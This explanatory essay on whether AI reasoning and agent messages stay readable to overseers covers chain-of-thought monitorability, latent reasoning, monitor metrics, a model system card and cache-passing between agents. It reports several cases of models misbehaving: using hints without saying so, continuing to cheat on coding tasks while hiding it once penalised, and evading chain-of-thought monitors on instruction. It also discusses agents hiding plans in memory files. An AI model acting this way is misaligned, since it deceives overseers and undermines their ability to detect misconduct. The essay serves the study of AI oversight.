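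A chain of thought differs from the account that Claude 3.5 Haiku gave of how it had added 36 and 59. The model wrote that account after it had answered, so the account could not have influenced the answer. A model writes a chain of thought before its answer and uses it as input while generating the answer.

### Why hard problems put the working on the page

To produce a token, a language model passes numbers up through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer can use results from the layers below, including their results for earlier tokens, but nothing travels back down. If a problem needs more consecutive steps than the stack allows, the model can't finish it in one pass. It can write down an intermediate result instead, and that token then enters at the bottom of the stack on the next pass. For a model with L layers that writes n tokens, the longest chain of steps in which each depends on the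 one before is about

L × n

With 100 layers, that is about 100 steps for one token and 100,000 for 1,000 tokens.

This is an upper limit, and a model may use very little of it. If the model wrote only full stops, they would carry no results back to the first layer, and the longest useful chain would again be 100 steps. Many problems that seem to need a long chain can also be solved with a short one. For example, a model could add 300 numbers in nine rounds by adding them in pairs, then adding the totals in pairs, and so on. The limit matters for problems in which each step needs the result of the previous one.

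Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, therefore distinguish tasks hard enough that the text is a necessary part of the computation from easy ones, where the text may be a rationalisation that has nothing to do with how the model got its answer. Averaging three payslips is easy, so if the benefits office's language model writes "(1,780 + 1,780 + 2,260) ÷ 3 = 1,940", a clerk can check the arithmetic, but the model may have arrived at 1,940 some other way.

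Models also write out reasoning when they don't need to, because training has made it a habit. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a joint paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) looked at cases in which reading the text had exposed misbehaviour. According to a passage that Crouse (2025) quotes in *Monitor AI’s Decision-Making Black Box*, it was unclear how many of these successes occurred because the models needed to write out their reasoning and how many because they did so out of habit. Further training could change the habit quite easily, but models that need to write out their reasoning will keep doing so until they can do the same work without writing.

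### What recurrent depth changes

One way to let a model do more work without writing is recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer. The model passes its internal state through the same layers several times before it writes the next token. With r passes per token, the longest chain becomes

L × r × n

In a model with 100 layers, two passes allow 200 steps per token, so 500 tokens reach the 100,000 steps that took 1,000 tokens with one pass. A thousand passes would reach the same depth with a single token, leaving no written reasoning to read. Hashim explains that extra passes appeal to developers commercially because they get more performance out of a smaller, cheaper model.

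Text also carries little information per token. One token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry at most log₂(100,000), or about 16.6 bits, while a vector of 4,096 sixteen-bit numbers takes 65,536 bits to store, almost 4,000 times as many. But many of those bits may be redundant, or may record differences too small to affect the next layer. An ordinary model also passes vectors from earlier tokens to later ones at every layer, but only text carries information back to the first layer.

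Some experimental models reason without written steps. They feed the vector from the last layer back in as the next input, where an ordinary model would use a token. This is called latent reasoning, or often "neuralese" by critics.

### Whether the text gives the real reasons

Researchers can test whether a model relies on its chain of thought by altering the text and checking whether the answer changes. In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic did this by cutting models' reasoning short or inserting mistakes. The answers changed often on some tasks and hardly ever on others. On most of the tasks, the larger and more capable models relied on the text less.

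In another test, the researcher asks the same question twice, once normally and once with a hint such as "I think the answer is 1020 but I'm curious to hear what you think". If the answer switches to 1020, the hint caused the change, and a faithful chain of thought would mention it. Yanda Chen and colleagues ran such tests on reasoning models in 2025 and found that the models often used a hint without mentioning it.

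Copying a hint takes almost no computation, so the model had no need to write anything down in these cases. The result therefore doesn't show that models can hide the working for a long calculation, only that we can't infer much from an omission. An applicant's postcode may have affected a benefits decision even if the chain of thought never mentions it.

Mickens objects more generally that words can always fail to represent the computation. This is hard to dispute because the text and the computation are different things. Emmons and colleagues also accept that nobody can measure faithfulness directly.

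*Monitoring Monitorability* replies that the same worry applies to any partial view of a system, including its actions and its activations. Most practical purposes, it argues, don't require full faithfulness, only that an observer can detect a particular property, such as whether the system is about to cause harm. A text can leave out most of the computation and still contain a sentence that reveals a plan. But a text that helps a monitor catch misconduct may not explain why the housing applicant was refused.

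### Measuring monitorability

OpenAI's tests give a second model, the monitor, a record of what the first model did and ask it a question to which the researchers already know the answer, such as whether a hint changed the first model's answer or whether the first model cheated on a coding task. The score, called g-mean², multiplies the share of real cases the monitor catches by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80 per cent and clears 90 per cent scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. One that flags everything scores zero because it clears no innocent cases. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that reading the chain of thought can be far more effective than watching actions and outputs alone.

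Emmons and colleagues propose a check that takes fewer resources, in which a language model grades each chain of thought from 0 to 4 on legibility (whether a person can follow it) and on coverage (whether it contains all the reasoning that person would need to reach the same answer). They graded only correct answers to hard questions, because the model must have done the necessary reasoning somewhere to reach them. Five models available in 2025 scored between 97 and 100 per cent of the maximum for legibility, and between 95 and 99 per cent for coverage.

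These scores are high, but they come from models that were given no incentive to hide anything. A chain of thought could also contain a complete, readable derivation that the model didn't use. Emmons and colleagues present the check as an early warning for developers to use alongside tests in which a model tries to evade its monitor.

### Monitoring reasoning that nobody wrote down

If latent reasoning replaced text, developers would have to monitor the vectors. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, August 2026) compared the two kinds of reasoning using versions of a small Llama model with 1 billion parameters. Some versions answered immediately, some wrote out their steps, and some used latent reasoning.

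| Version | School maths, correct answers | Common-sense questions, correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer | 25.5% | 68.3% |
| Latent reasoning (two methods) | 55.5% and 56.1% | 66.4% and 64.4% |
| Written reasoning | 61.9% | 62.9% |

The researchers then trained every version to rely on hints and tested how well monitors detected when a hint had changed the answer. The most consistent monitor was a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations as the model answers. It worked about as well whether the reasoning was written or latent. Monitors that read the written steps matched the probe only in maths, where they could spot the hint's influence when the calculation led to a different number from the answer. Common-sense questions rarely produced such a clear mismatch. Translating the latent vectors back into text closed the gap in maths but not on the common-sense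 questions.

Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the task and the monitor's access to the model's internals mattered more than the type of reasoning. This is encouraging, but the model was tiny by current standards and its chains of reasoning were short. The probe also had to be trained on labelled examples of the exact behaviour it was meant to detect, whereas someone reading a chain of thought can notice a kind of misconduct that nobody had labelled.

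### What it costs to keep the text clear

Training a model only for correct answers can make its written reasoning harder to check. In 2024 Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model this way on school maths problems. People who checked its solutions under time pressure made nearly twice as many mistakes as they did with solutions from a less heavily trained model.

One remedy is a prover-verifier game, in which a large model, the prover, writes solutions and a much smaller one, the verifier, predicts whether each is correct. The prover plays two roles. In the helpful role, it is rewarded for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the other, for wrong solutions that convince it. The verifier learns from both and becomes harder to fool, so the helpful prover has to write steps that are easier to check.

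Over several rounds, people became more accurate at checking the helpful prover's solutions, even though no person had taken part in the training. They also became less accurate at checking the deceptive prover's solutions, so the training had made that prover more convincing too. The helpful prover was somewhat less accurate than a model trained only to be correct. This difference is the best-known measurement of the legibility tax, although it concerns finished solutions to easy problems, not the long private reasoning of later models.

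OpenAI has described another drawback, which it calls the monitorability tax. A small model that reasons at length can sometimes match a larger model that writes less, and its longer text is easier to monitor, but it needs more computation. If the small model costs a fifth as much per token but writes ten times as many tokens, the bill doubles, and the user waits longer. Inc. Russia points out that this adds up quickly for a company that handles millions of requests.

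Rewarding the model directly for well-behaved reasoning can backfire. In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model when its reasoning mentioned cheating on coding tasks. With enough of this training, the model continued to cheat but stopped writing about it. OpenAI has since had a policy of not grading chains of thought during reinforcement learning, though it later found that it had accidentally graded them for several models. Its investigation found no clear loss of monitorability. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* judged that the evidence removed about 80 per cent of the extra concern the accident would otherwise have caused about deploying those models.

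In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) describe a way to make a model's chain of thought easier to monitor without training against a monitor. They add a training stage that rewards the chain of thought for being informative about the model's output, meaning that reading it makes the output easier to predict. This improved monitorability in all three models they tried it on. The reasoning of all three had become harder to monitor, and they included one trained to write very compressed text and one trained against a monitor. A private code, like those Dingeto found in small artificial systems, could in principle also be informative about the output, so developers would still need to check that people can read the chain of thought.

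### GPT-6 Astra

In early September 2026, *The Information* reported, citing an anonymous source, that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, did not deny the report, but replied that the depth of Astra's computation "is within a factor of two of GPT-4". If GPT-4 had 100 layers, Astra could do at most about 200 consecutive steps before writing a token, so it would still need to write at length to solve a problem that took 100,000 consecutive steps.

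Pachocki's figure is good evidence against the claim that Astra reasons entirely in neuralese, but many critics had a different concern. According to Fortune (2026), several safety researchers were less worried about Astra's own reasoning than about other companies, which might copy the technique and take it further, and one of these researchers urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard.

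Astra proved harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, reports a "substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability". It also includes tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI).

| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Control over its own reasoning text (OpenAI, texts of 750 to 1,250 tokens) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
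| Control over its own reasoning text (AISI) | 48% | 93% |
| Maths solved without written reasoning (AISI) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |

The first two rows measure how often a model follows an instruction about its reasoning text, such as to use only lowercase letters. Models control short texts more easily, so OpenAI compares texts of similar length. GPT-5.5 Thinking, an earlier model, followed such instructions only 1.7 per cent of the time at the same length. The last row covers competition problems that the model solves half the time without writing any working. It measures their difficulty by how long they take people. AISI warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its score.

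Most of the fall in monitorability came from shorter reasoning. Astra's chains of thought were empty or nearly empty more often than Sol's, and they frequently left out the evidence a monitor needed. In several tests, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared longer chains of thought of equal length. The gap remained in a test on health questions, where a patient's stated opinion shifted Astra's answers but the chain of thought gave reasons that looked independent of that opinion. Chen and colleagues had found the same kind of omission in their hint experiments. Astra's actions revealed more than Sol's to a monitor that saw only actions, but a monitor that saw everything still did worse on Astra overall.

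OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could sometimes avoid detection when testers told it to. OpenAI found no sign that the model could hide the reasoning needed for a hard task in unrelated text, which is to be expected if the argument about necessity is correct. OpenAI also says Astra is better aligned than Sol, meaning that it is less likely to violate safety restrictions.

People outside OpenAI usually see only a summary of the reasoning, not the raw text. AISI could generally follow Astra's raw reasoning, although it was more compressed than Sol's and contained more phrases with unclear meanings. But up to 80 per cent of the summaries were missing from long simulated cybersecurity tasks.

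### What made Astra harder to monitor

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that none of 13 models could control its reasoning text more than 15.4 per cent of the time. Control fell as models reasoned for longer or received more reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful answers. In one small open model, it fell more than tenfold during that stage. But in Astra, control increased during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI was still investigating why. The company was "fairly confident" that it had not put significant direct pressure on the text by grading it, and "quite confident" that architecture changes were not the cause.

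The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reported OpenAI's statement as a denial that architecture had caused the overall fall in monitorability. But the statement covered only the model's control over its text. Monitorability can also fall when a model can solve problems without writing, because that leaves less text to read.

The distinction became important on 10 November, when Pachocki and colleagues (2026) published a broader study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* They found that better pretraining and some architectural changes improve a model's ability to reason without writing, while reinforcement learning and training on text generated by other models can increase its control over what it writes. These findings are consistent with the system card, because the card's denial did not cover the ability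 to reason without writing, which is where the study found that architecture matters.

Recurrent depth is unlikely to explain the whole change. If Pachocki's figure is right, Astra has at most twice the depth of GPT-4, while AISI's measure of unwritten maths rose almost ninefold from Sol to Astra. A modest increase in depth could have a disproportionate effect, since a model limited to 100 steps can't solve a problem that needs 150, but a model with 200 can. But better pretraining would also let a model do more with each step, and OpenAI's pretraining had been improving quickly.

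OpenAI measures that improvement by perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. A model that typically gives the correct next token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and lower is better. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the company's published figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, then a huge improvement up to GPT-6.2. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that this pattern is partly an artefact of how OpenAI measured perplexity. If the trend is real, it is bad news for monitoring, because a company could choose not to loop its models' layers but is unlikely to stop making its models better at predicting text.

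Pachocki and colleagues expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their chains of thought. They also call their two measures imperfect proxies. In its account of the study, Inc. Russia adds that models with more control over their text were no better at evading monitors in some tests. A high control score is therefore a warning sign, but it doesn't show that a model is hiding anything.

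Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's statement that its next release, GPT-6.2 Astra, evades chain-of-thought monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests, although monitors that also saw its actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises better results with fewer output tokens, including 22 per cent fewer on a test of professional work. OpenAI normally bills reasoning as output, so customers have a financial reason to welcome shorter chains of thought, even though longer ones are easier to monitor.

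## Agents that talk to each other in natural language

Many AI systems now divide a task among several language models, or several copies of one model, called agents. Engineers give each agent a role and let it send the others messages in ordinary language. These messages pass information between parts of the system, as the list of detected objects does in a self-driving car, but nobody has to decide in advance what fields they contain.

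### What a reader can recover from the log

*Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) tested two common arrangements of agents. In the sequential one, a planner writes a plan, a critic comments on it, a refiner rewrites it and a solver gives the answer. In the hierarchical one, specialist agents in code, maths and science work separately, and a summariser combines their results.

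One printed log shows how a sequential system got a school puzzle wrong. Thirty bees leave a hive, half as many return, sixty more leave, and then every bee still outside comes back. The last group should number 75, but the system answered 15. The critic approved the planner's figure of 15 on the grounds that only the first thirty bees counted, the refiner wrote that reading into the plan, and the solver followed it. An engineer could correct the critic's message and rerun the later agents to see whether the answer changes.

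Like a car's list of objects, the log contains everything the solver received from the other agents, but it doesn't show why the critic misread the puzzle.

### Agents whose goals are stored as text

In their 2023 paper *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, the philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argued that this kind of record could make very capable AI much safer. They use "language agent" to mean a language model connected to files of sentences that serve as its beliefs, goals, plans and observations. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Joon Sung Park and colleagues filled with such agents. The software records each resident's observations as sentences in a file. The model scores these memories for importance, draws general conclusions from them and adds a plan for the next day to the file. One resident, Sam Moore, spent a day persuading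 his neighbours to vote for him, and anyone could find the reason in his file, which included the goal of running in a local election.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also argue that a goal written in English is harder to get wrong than a mathematical reward. They start from an estimated chance of about 10 per cent that advanced AI escapes human control with catastrophic results. The figure falls to 1.9 or 0.05 per cent, depending on how strongly they weight the benefits of language agents. They offer these numbers as illustrations, and the numbers depend on their argument being sound.

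The files do influence behaviour, because the model receives their sentences as input whenever it plans. But the model also selects the relevant memories and writes the plan, and nobody can follow how it does either of these things. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept this, but reply that human planning also depends on neurons nobody can read, yet we still explain people's actions by their reasons.

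That reply works only if the written reasons are the real ones. The paper discusses an experiment by Miles Turpin and colleagues in which models gave reasons that left out a bias in the prompt. It treats this as a minor concern, partly because the researchers had planted the bias deliberately. But an agent that reads emails and web pages is constantly receiving text from people who want to influence it, so biased prompts are a normal part of its work.

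They also consider a model that secretly pursues a goal of its own, and give three reasons to doubt that it would succeed:

- Nobody tells the model that its output controls an agent. This is no longer a safe assumption. In the standard design that Liu (2026), in *Beyond Tokens*, describes, each agent gets a prompt stating its role, and often tools as well.
- The model's weights don't change while the agent runs, so it would have to store any long-term plan in the files. This is a stronger point, and it applies to any agent built this way.
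- A plan stored in the files would not be secret. That depends on whether a reader would recognise it. A harmless-looking sentence could remind the same model of something it doesn't say, much as Dingeto's small networks used false wording to carry real information.

As a further safeguard, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest keeping a model no more capable than GPT-4 at the centre of the agent and improving the agent's memory and tools instead. A reader of the Alignment Forum copy of their paper worried that their approach would be too slow or uncompetitive. Developers have since moved on to much stronger models.

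### Passing internal numbers instead of words

Messages in words take time because the sender has to write them one token at a time and the receiver then has to read them. Some researchers skip both steps by giving the receiver the sender's KV cache. When a model reads text, it stores two vectors in this cache, a key and a value, for every token at every layer, so that it doesn't have to calculate them again. The cache holds much of what the model has worked out about the text, and a second model can use it if the vectors are in the right form.

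*Cache-to-Cache* (Fu, Min and colleagues, 2025) converts the numbers with a small trained network called a fuser. Both models read the same question. The fuser combines their caches and adds the result to the receiver's own, and a learned switch for each layer can turn the addition off. LatentMAS, built by Zou and colleagues, removes words from the reasoning as well. Each agent does up to 80 steps of latent reasoning and then passes its whole cache to the next agent, and only the last agent writes any text.

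| | Cache-to-Cache | LatentMAS |
|---|---|---|
| What one agent sends | Its cache for the question, converted by a fuser | Its whole cache, including its unwritten reasoning |
| Which models can take part | Different families and sizes, with a fuser trained for each pair | Models whose layers have the same shape, with no training |
| Reported accuracy gain over text | 3.1 to 5.4 points | 2.8% (sequential), 4.6% (hierarchical) |
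| Output tokens compared with text | The sender writes none (80 in one test) | 70.8% fewer (sequential), 83.7% fewer (hierarchical) |
| Speed compared with text | 1.5 to 14.4 times as fast | 4 times (sequential), 4.3 times (hierarchical) |

These figures are the best available measure of what is lost when agents exchange messages in plain language, but the accuracy gains are smaller than they first appear. The main Cache-to-Cache tests used a very small receiving model, with 0.6 billion parameters. The next table shows its average scores on four multiple-choice tests. Every result that involved a second model used the same one.

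| What the receiver had | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 37.0% |
| Further training, but no second model | 41.5% |
| A text message from a different model | 42.6% |
| A fused cache from a copy of itself | 46.4% |
| A fused cache from a different model | 48.0% |

The copy of the receiver had no information that the receiver lacked, yet its cache produced 3.8 of the 5.4 points by which Cache-to-Cache beat text. The fuser had also been trained on 500,000 examples, while the text system had no extra training. Most of the lead therefore seems to come from added training and computation, and much less from information that text did not convey.

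The speed figures need a similar correction, because the 14-fold gain came from a sender that often failed to follow its instructions and wrote at great length. Fu and colleagues report an average gain of 2.5-fold, which matches the mean for the other two senders. In a typical case, the sender took 1.3 seconds to write its message, while fusing the caches took 0.09 seconds.

The 14.6 per cent accuracy gain often credited to LatentMAS is measured against a single model working alone. Its gains over text agents look smaller in the detailed results. A simple average of the differences in the paper's tables is about 1.4 percentage points for the sequential arrangement and 0.9 for the hierarchical one.

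Zou and colleagues also tested a version in which the agents reasoned in words but passed each other caches. This version scored lower than the all-text system: 90.1 against 92.3 per cent on school maths, 68.0 against 69.5 on coding and 71.2 against 75.0 on medical questions. On these three tests, sending messages in plain language did not reduce accuracy. LatentMAS did better than the all-text system only when its agents stopped reasoning in words too. Its savings in time and tokens are much larger and more consistent than its gains in accuracy, and are the stronger commercial argument for giving up words.

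### Getting some of the words back

LatentMAS has a "debug mode", in which each agent also writes a text from the same context. Zou and colleagues checked 100 of these texts by hand. The text was right in 77 of the 80 cases where the system's final answer was right, and it contained an error in 18 of the 20 cases where the answer was wrong. In one failure, the refiner wrote that a doll cost as much as three action figures plus a toy car, although in the question it cost as much as three action figures. The final answer contained the same mistake.

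This is useful for finding faults, but the next agent never receives the text, so an engineer who corrected the doll's price there would change nothing. The text and the hidden reasoning may also agree because the same model found the same question hard, so their agreement is weak evidence that the text describes the reasoning.

Newer designs try to support a wider choice of models or keep some words in the exchange. *StateBridge* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sends only vectors from the sender's last layer and fits them to the receiver's input with a formula that needs no training. The paper tests this method on four models from two families. *HyLaT* (2026) uses two channels, one for detailed vectors and one for short plain-language messages. A supervisor can read the messages, but the vectors might contain something different. Liu therefore recommends that designers tie the two together,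 so that nobody can alter one without the other and their meanings have to match.

### Codes that agents invented

Researchers had encountered unreadable messages between agents before language models were common. In 2016, Jakob Foerster and colleagues trained agents to solve puzzles together by exchanging signals. The researchers didn't give the agents a vocabulary, so the agents learned to use the signals in whatever way improved their joint score.

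In *Translating Neuralese* (2017), Jacob Andreas, Anca Dragan and Dan Klein built a translator for such codes without a dictionary or examples of the same message in both languages. They treated a signal and an English phrase as equivalent if both would lead a listener to the same beliefs about the situation. In one game, for instance, a speaker tells a listener which of two pictured birds to choose. "The one with the red head" is a good translation of a signal if both would make the listener favour the same bird in the same situations. The method needs a collection of phrases that people have used in the same game, which is much easier to get for birds than for a long project with thousands of messages.

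Agents that start with English can also drift away from it. In 2017 Mike Lewis and colleagues at Facebook trained two programs on human negotiations and then had them practise against each other. When both kept learning, their language diverged from English, so the researchers kept one fixed. In 2019 Jason Lee, Kyunghyun Cho and Douwe Kiela had one agent translate French into English and a second translate that English into German. Training rewarded only the German, which improved while the English got worse. Also rewarding English that was fluent and matched a picture reduced the problem.

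Pressure to cut costs can also affect the language agents use. Weize Chen and colleagues trained language-model agents to use fewer tokens in a system called Optima, published in 2025. On some tasks, the agents performed better with less than a tenth of the tokens. But the reward also included a term for readable text, so the experiment doesn't show how saving tokens alone would affect the language. In all three studies, the researchers took a deliberate step to keep the messages readable, which is a reason for caution about training agents together purely on results, although two of the studies used programs far weaker than today's models.

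### Drexler's structured vectors

Eric Drexler has proposed a medium between words and raw vectors. In *Language for Intelligent Machines*, Drexler (2021) argued that machines should write in a medium of their own that is more expressive than human language and easier to compute with. He calls its contents quasilinguistic neural representations, or QNRs. A QNR joins vectors with labelled links, much as grammar joins words in a sentence, and the links can form any network. His longer report, *QNRs*, lists communication between agents as one of the uses.

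A vector can carry detail that a description in words leaves out. A witness might describe a face as "thin, with a long nose", which fits thousands of people, whereas about a hundred numbers can specify one face quite closely. Translating those numbers back into words would lose most of that detail, but a reader would still know that they described a face and roughly what kind.

Drexler expects quasilinguistic neural representations (QNRs) to be partly readable because each vector would tend to stand for one thing and each link for one relationship. In *QNR prospects are important for AI alignment research*, he describes the worst case he considers plausible, in which people could tell what a passage was about (stars rather than molecules, for example) but not what it claimed. That would be enough to find a discussion of weapons, but not to check whether a benefits decision was correct.

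One commenter objected that if a system with readable structures performs as well as an opaque one, the complicated computation must still be happening, probably in the parts nobody constrained. Concept bottlenecks have shown this weakness. Drexler replied that the commenter was imagining a single agent trying to cram its knowledge in wherever it can. He expects many systems to draw on a large shared store of knowledge, with opaque networks supplying skills such as driving and conversation. People could inspect and correct the store, but the networks that use it would remain opaque.

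### Why companies still use words

Suppose a travel company's agent books a room through a hotel's agent. The two companies probably use different models and may replace them at any time. Messages in English would still work after a replacement, whereas a fuser would need retraining. Ten models that all sent caches to one another would need 90 fusers. Both companies would also need access to the models' internals, which companies that sell models as an online service don't normally provide.

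Shared protocols reinforce the use of natural language between agents. Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol in November 2024 to connect models to tools and data, and Google announced Agent2Agent in April 2025 to connect agents from different suppliers. Both standardise messages made of text and structured data, so a new supplier can join without revealing how its model works.

Caches are also large. For a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, the cache for 10,000 tokens takes up about 1.3 gigabytes. Sending it over a link that carries one gigabyte a second takes 1.3 seconds, which is how long the sender in Fu's test took to write its message. Liu also warns of security problems, because a faulty or malicious cache can affect later answers without leaving a readable trace, and checks that look only at the text can miss tampering.

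These obstacles mostly disappear when one company runs many copies of its own model on the same machines. The copies need no converter, the cache travels almost no distance, and no outside partner has to read the messages. Liu classes twelve of the eighteen works in his survey as assuming that the sender and receiver are the same model.

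## The bitter lesson as an argument against designed legibility

Agents that exchange caches instead of words gain speed and a little accuracy. A broader argument, based on a two-page essay about the history of AI, is that every readable design will eventually lose to an opaque one, because readable designs depend on human ideas while opaque ones can use whatever extra computation becomes available.

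### Seventy years of overtaken methods

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argues that throughout the history of AI, general methods that exploit computation have outperformed methods built on human knowledge by a large margin. He attributes this to the falling cost of computation. Researchers tend to plan as if they will always have the computers they have now, which would make adding their own knowledge of a problem one of the few ways to improve results. But soon after a typical project ends, far more computation becomes available, and the methods that can use it perform better.

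Most chess researchers had tried to use human understanding of the game, but the program that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 relied on a massive search through possible moves. The same happened in Go about 20 years later, after researchers had put enormous effort into avoiding search. Go programs also learned by playing against themselves. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, some entrants built in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract, and lost to statistical methods that did much more calculation. Early vision researchers wrote programs that looked for edges and other features they had chosen, but neural networks that learned their own features did much better.

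Chess is a slightly weaker example than this suggests, because Kasparov's opponent, Deep Blue, also scored positions with a formula that people had written with help from grandmasters. Later events favour Sutton, though. By 2024, Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, had replaced its hand-written scoring with a neural network.

Sutton accepts that built-in knowledge always helps at first. Progress then levels off, partly because adding knowledge takes time away from work on general methods, and partly because it complicates a program in ways that make extra computation harder to use.

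### The step Sutton does not take

The essay is about performance and doesn't discuss whether people can understand the winning systems. Turning it into an argument against legible design takes two more claims:

1. General methods that use more computation eventually overtake systems with built-in human knowledge.
2. People can read a system only if it is made of concepts they already have.
3. Making a system out of those concepts builds in human knowledge.
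4. Opaque systems will therefore eventually overtake legible ones.

Sutton comes closest to arguing against designed legibility when he calls the contents of minds "irredeemably complex" and tells researchers to stop looking for simple ways to think about space, objects or other agents. If trained networks are also that complex, any short account of what a network has learned will leave most of it out. That would be as much a problem for explaining opaque models afterwards as for designing legible ones.

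### Fixing what a system knows, or only how it reports

The claim that readable parts amount to built-in knowledge is the weakest of the three. It is true of MYCIN, whose rules stated which organisms cause meningitis, and expert systems did decline much as Sutton describes. Lean is a counterexample, because it fixes the form of a proof but contains no advice on how to find one. Claude could search for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with as much computation as Anthropic would pay for, without anyone having to change Lean's rules.

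Rule 14 in the benefits office is safe for a different reason. It defines who should get housing support, so a network that gave a different answer would be wrong, however well it was trained. The language model that fills in the table makes estimates, and the agency can replace it with a better one without changing the table or the rule.

A concept bottleneck is more exposed to the bitter lesson. Its developers let training decide how to recognise each of ten signs of arthritis, but they fixed the list of signs. If an eleventh matters, more data and computation won't add it. Nor will they add a field for gestures to a self-driving car's list of objects if its designers left one out. These formats limit what the system can learn as well as how it reports. English, Python and Lean are much less restrictive because people and machines can define new terms in them.

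A system can also learn a readable interface. Models learned English from human text, and training on hard problems taught them to use it at length, so nobody had to write the rules for a chain of thought. OpenAI's prover-verifier game showed that developers can also improve clarity with computation instead of human labour. The danger is that training produces whatever the reward measures. When OpenAI penalised a model for talking about cheating, the model learned to keep cheating without mentioning it.

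### Two curves

The argument also depends on how the cost of legibility changes as computation grows. Suppose an unrestricted system scores 20 points with one unit of computation, C, and gains 10 with each tenfold increase:

S(C) = 20 + 10 × log₁₀(C)

A legible system might always need ten times as much computation for the same result. Its score would then be S(C ÷ 10), which is always 10 points lower than S(C). A system built on human knowledge might instead start at 30 and close half the remaining distance to a ceiling of 45 with each tenfold increase in computation. All these numbers are invented.

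| Computation | Unrestricted | Legible, fixed cost | Human knowledge, with a ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| 10 | 30 | 20 | 37.5 |
| 100 | 40 | 30 | 41.3 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 40 | 43.1 |
| 10,000 | 60 | 50 | 44.1 |

On a graph of performance against computation, with computation on a logarithmic scale, the unrestricted system and the legible one are parallel straight lines. The system with a ceiling starts above both but flattens out, and both eventually pass it. Sutton's history is about systems with such a ceiling. It gives no reason to expect a fixed disadvantage to grow, and a legible system with one benefits from cheaper computation as much as the unrestricted system does.

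A system that needs a fixed multiple of the computation its rival needs will reach the same score later. If the computation available to developers doubled every six months, the delay would be about 20 months for a system that needed ten times as much, and under a month for one that needed 10 per cent more. OpenAI's weight-sparse models, which need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, would be between three and five years behind.

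The sparse models would stay only that far behind if the compute multiple held steady, and there is little evidence that it does. Guide Labs' forecasts for its concept module are too uncertain to show a constant multiple, and most of that network is opaque. No measurement so far shows that a large model can be made readable throughout with a small, fixed multiple of the usual compute.

The disadvantage of written reasoning depends on the alternative. If recurrent depth or better pretraining lets a rival's system do the same work without writing out its reasoning, a company that requires written reasoning becomes less competitive, even though its own system hasn't changed.

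### The structure that successful networks keep

A week after Sutton's essay appeared, the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* that human design had only moved elsewhere. His main example was convolution, in which an image network applies the same small set of weights at every position. Because people built this in, a network that learns to recognise a wheel in one corner of a picture can recognise it anywhere. Brooks thought that making the network learn this instead would multiply the computation needed for training many times. Sutton concedes in his essay that vision networks still use convolution and a few similar assumptions.

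Brooks also described a network that read a stop sign with tape on it as a 45 mph speed limit. People avoid this mistake because they know that stop signs are red, and their vision corrects for changes in lighting. Developers could collect and label millions more pictures until a network learned to do the same, but Brooks considered that just another way for people to supply knowledge. He wanted researchers to count all the resources a method uses, including data, electricity and the work of designing networks. He said that a self-driving car's computers use 2,500 watts and a human brain uses 20.

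Some of Brooks's objections to Sutton have held up poorly. He expected slower progress in chips to weaken Sutton's case, but companies bought more chips, and GPT-4 took more than 50 times as much computation to train as GPT-3 had three years earlier. The structure that convolution builds into a network also turned out to be unnecessary with enough training data. In 2020 Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google showed that a transformer without convolution did worse than convolutional networks when trained on about a million images, but better when trained on 300 million.

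A larger problem for defenders of legible design is that convolution doesn't make a network readable. People understand why networks use it, but they still can't follow how the finished network recognises a dog. Brooks gives good reasons to think people will keep designing AI systems, but a system can contain a lot of human design and still be opaque.

Scarce data protects readable models more directly. Hospitals can't increase the number of pneumonia deaths available for training, and Caruana's readable model did as well as opaque models on the records available. Tabular foundation models have weakened this protection by letting developers substitute computation for data that nobody could collect.

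### Sutton on language models

In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Richard Sutton was unsure whether language models were a case of the bitter lesson. They use enormous amounts of computation, but they also take in enormous amounts of human knowledge from their training text. Sutton expects systems that learn from the results of their own actions to overtake language models.

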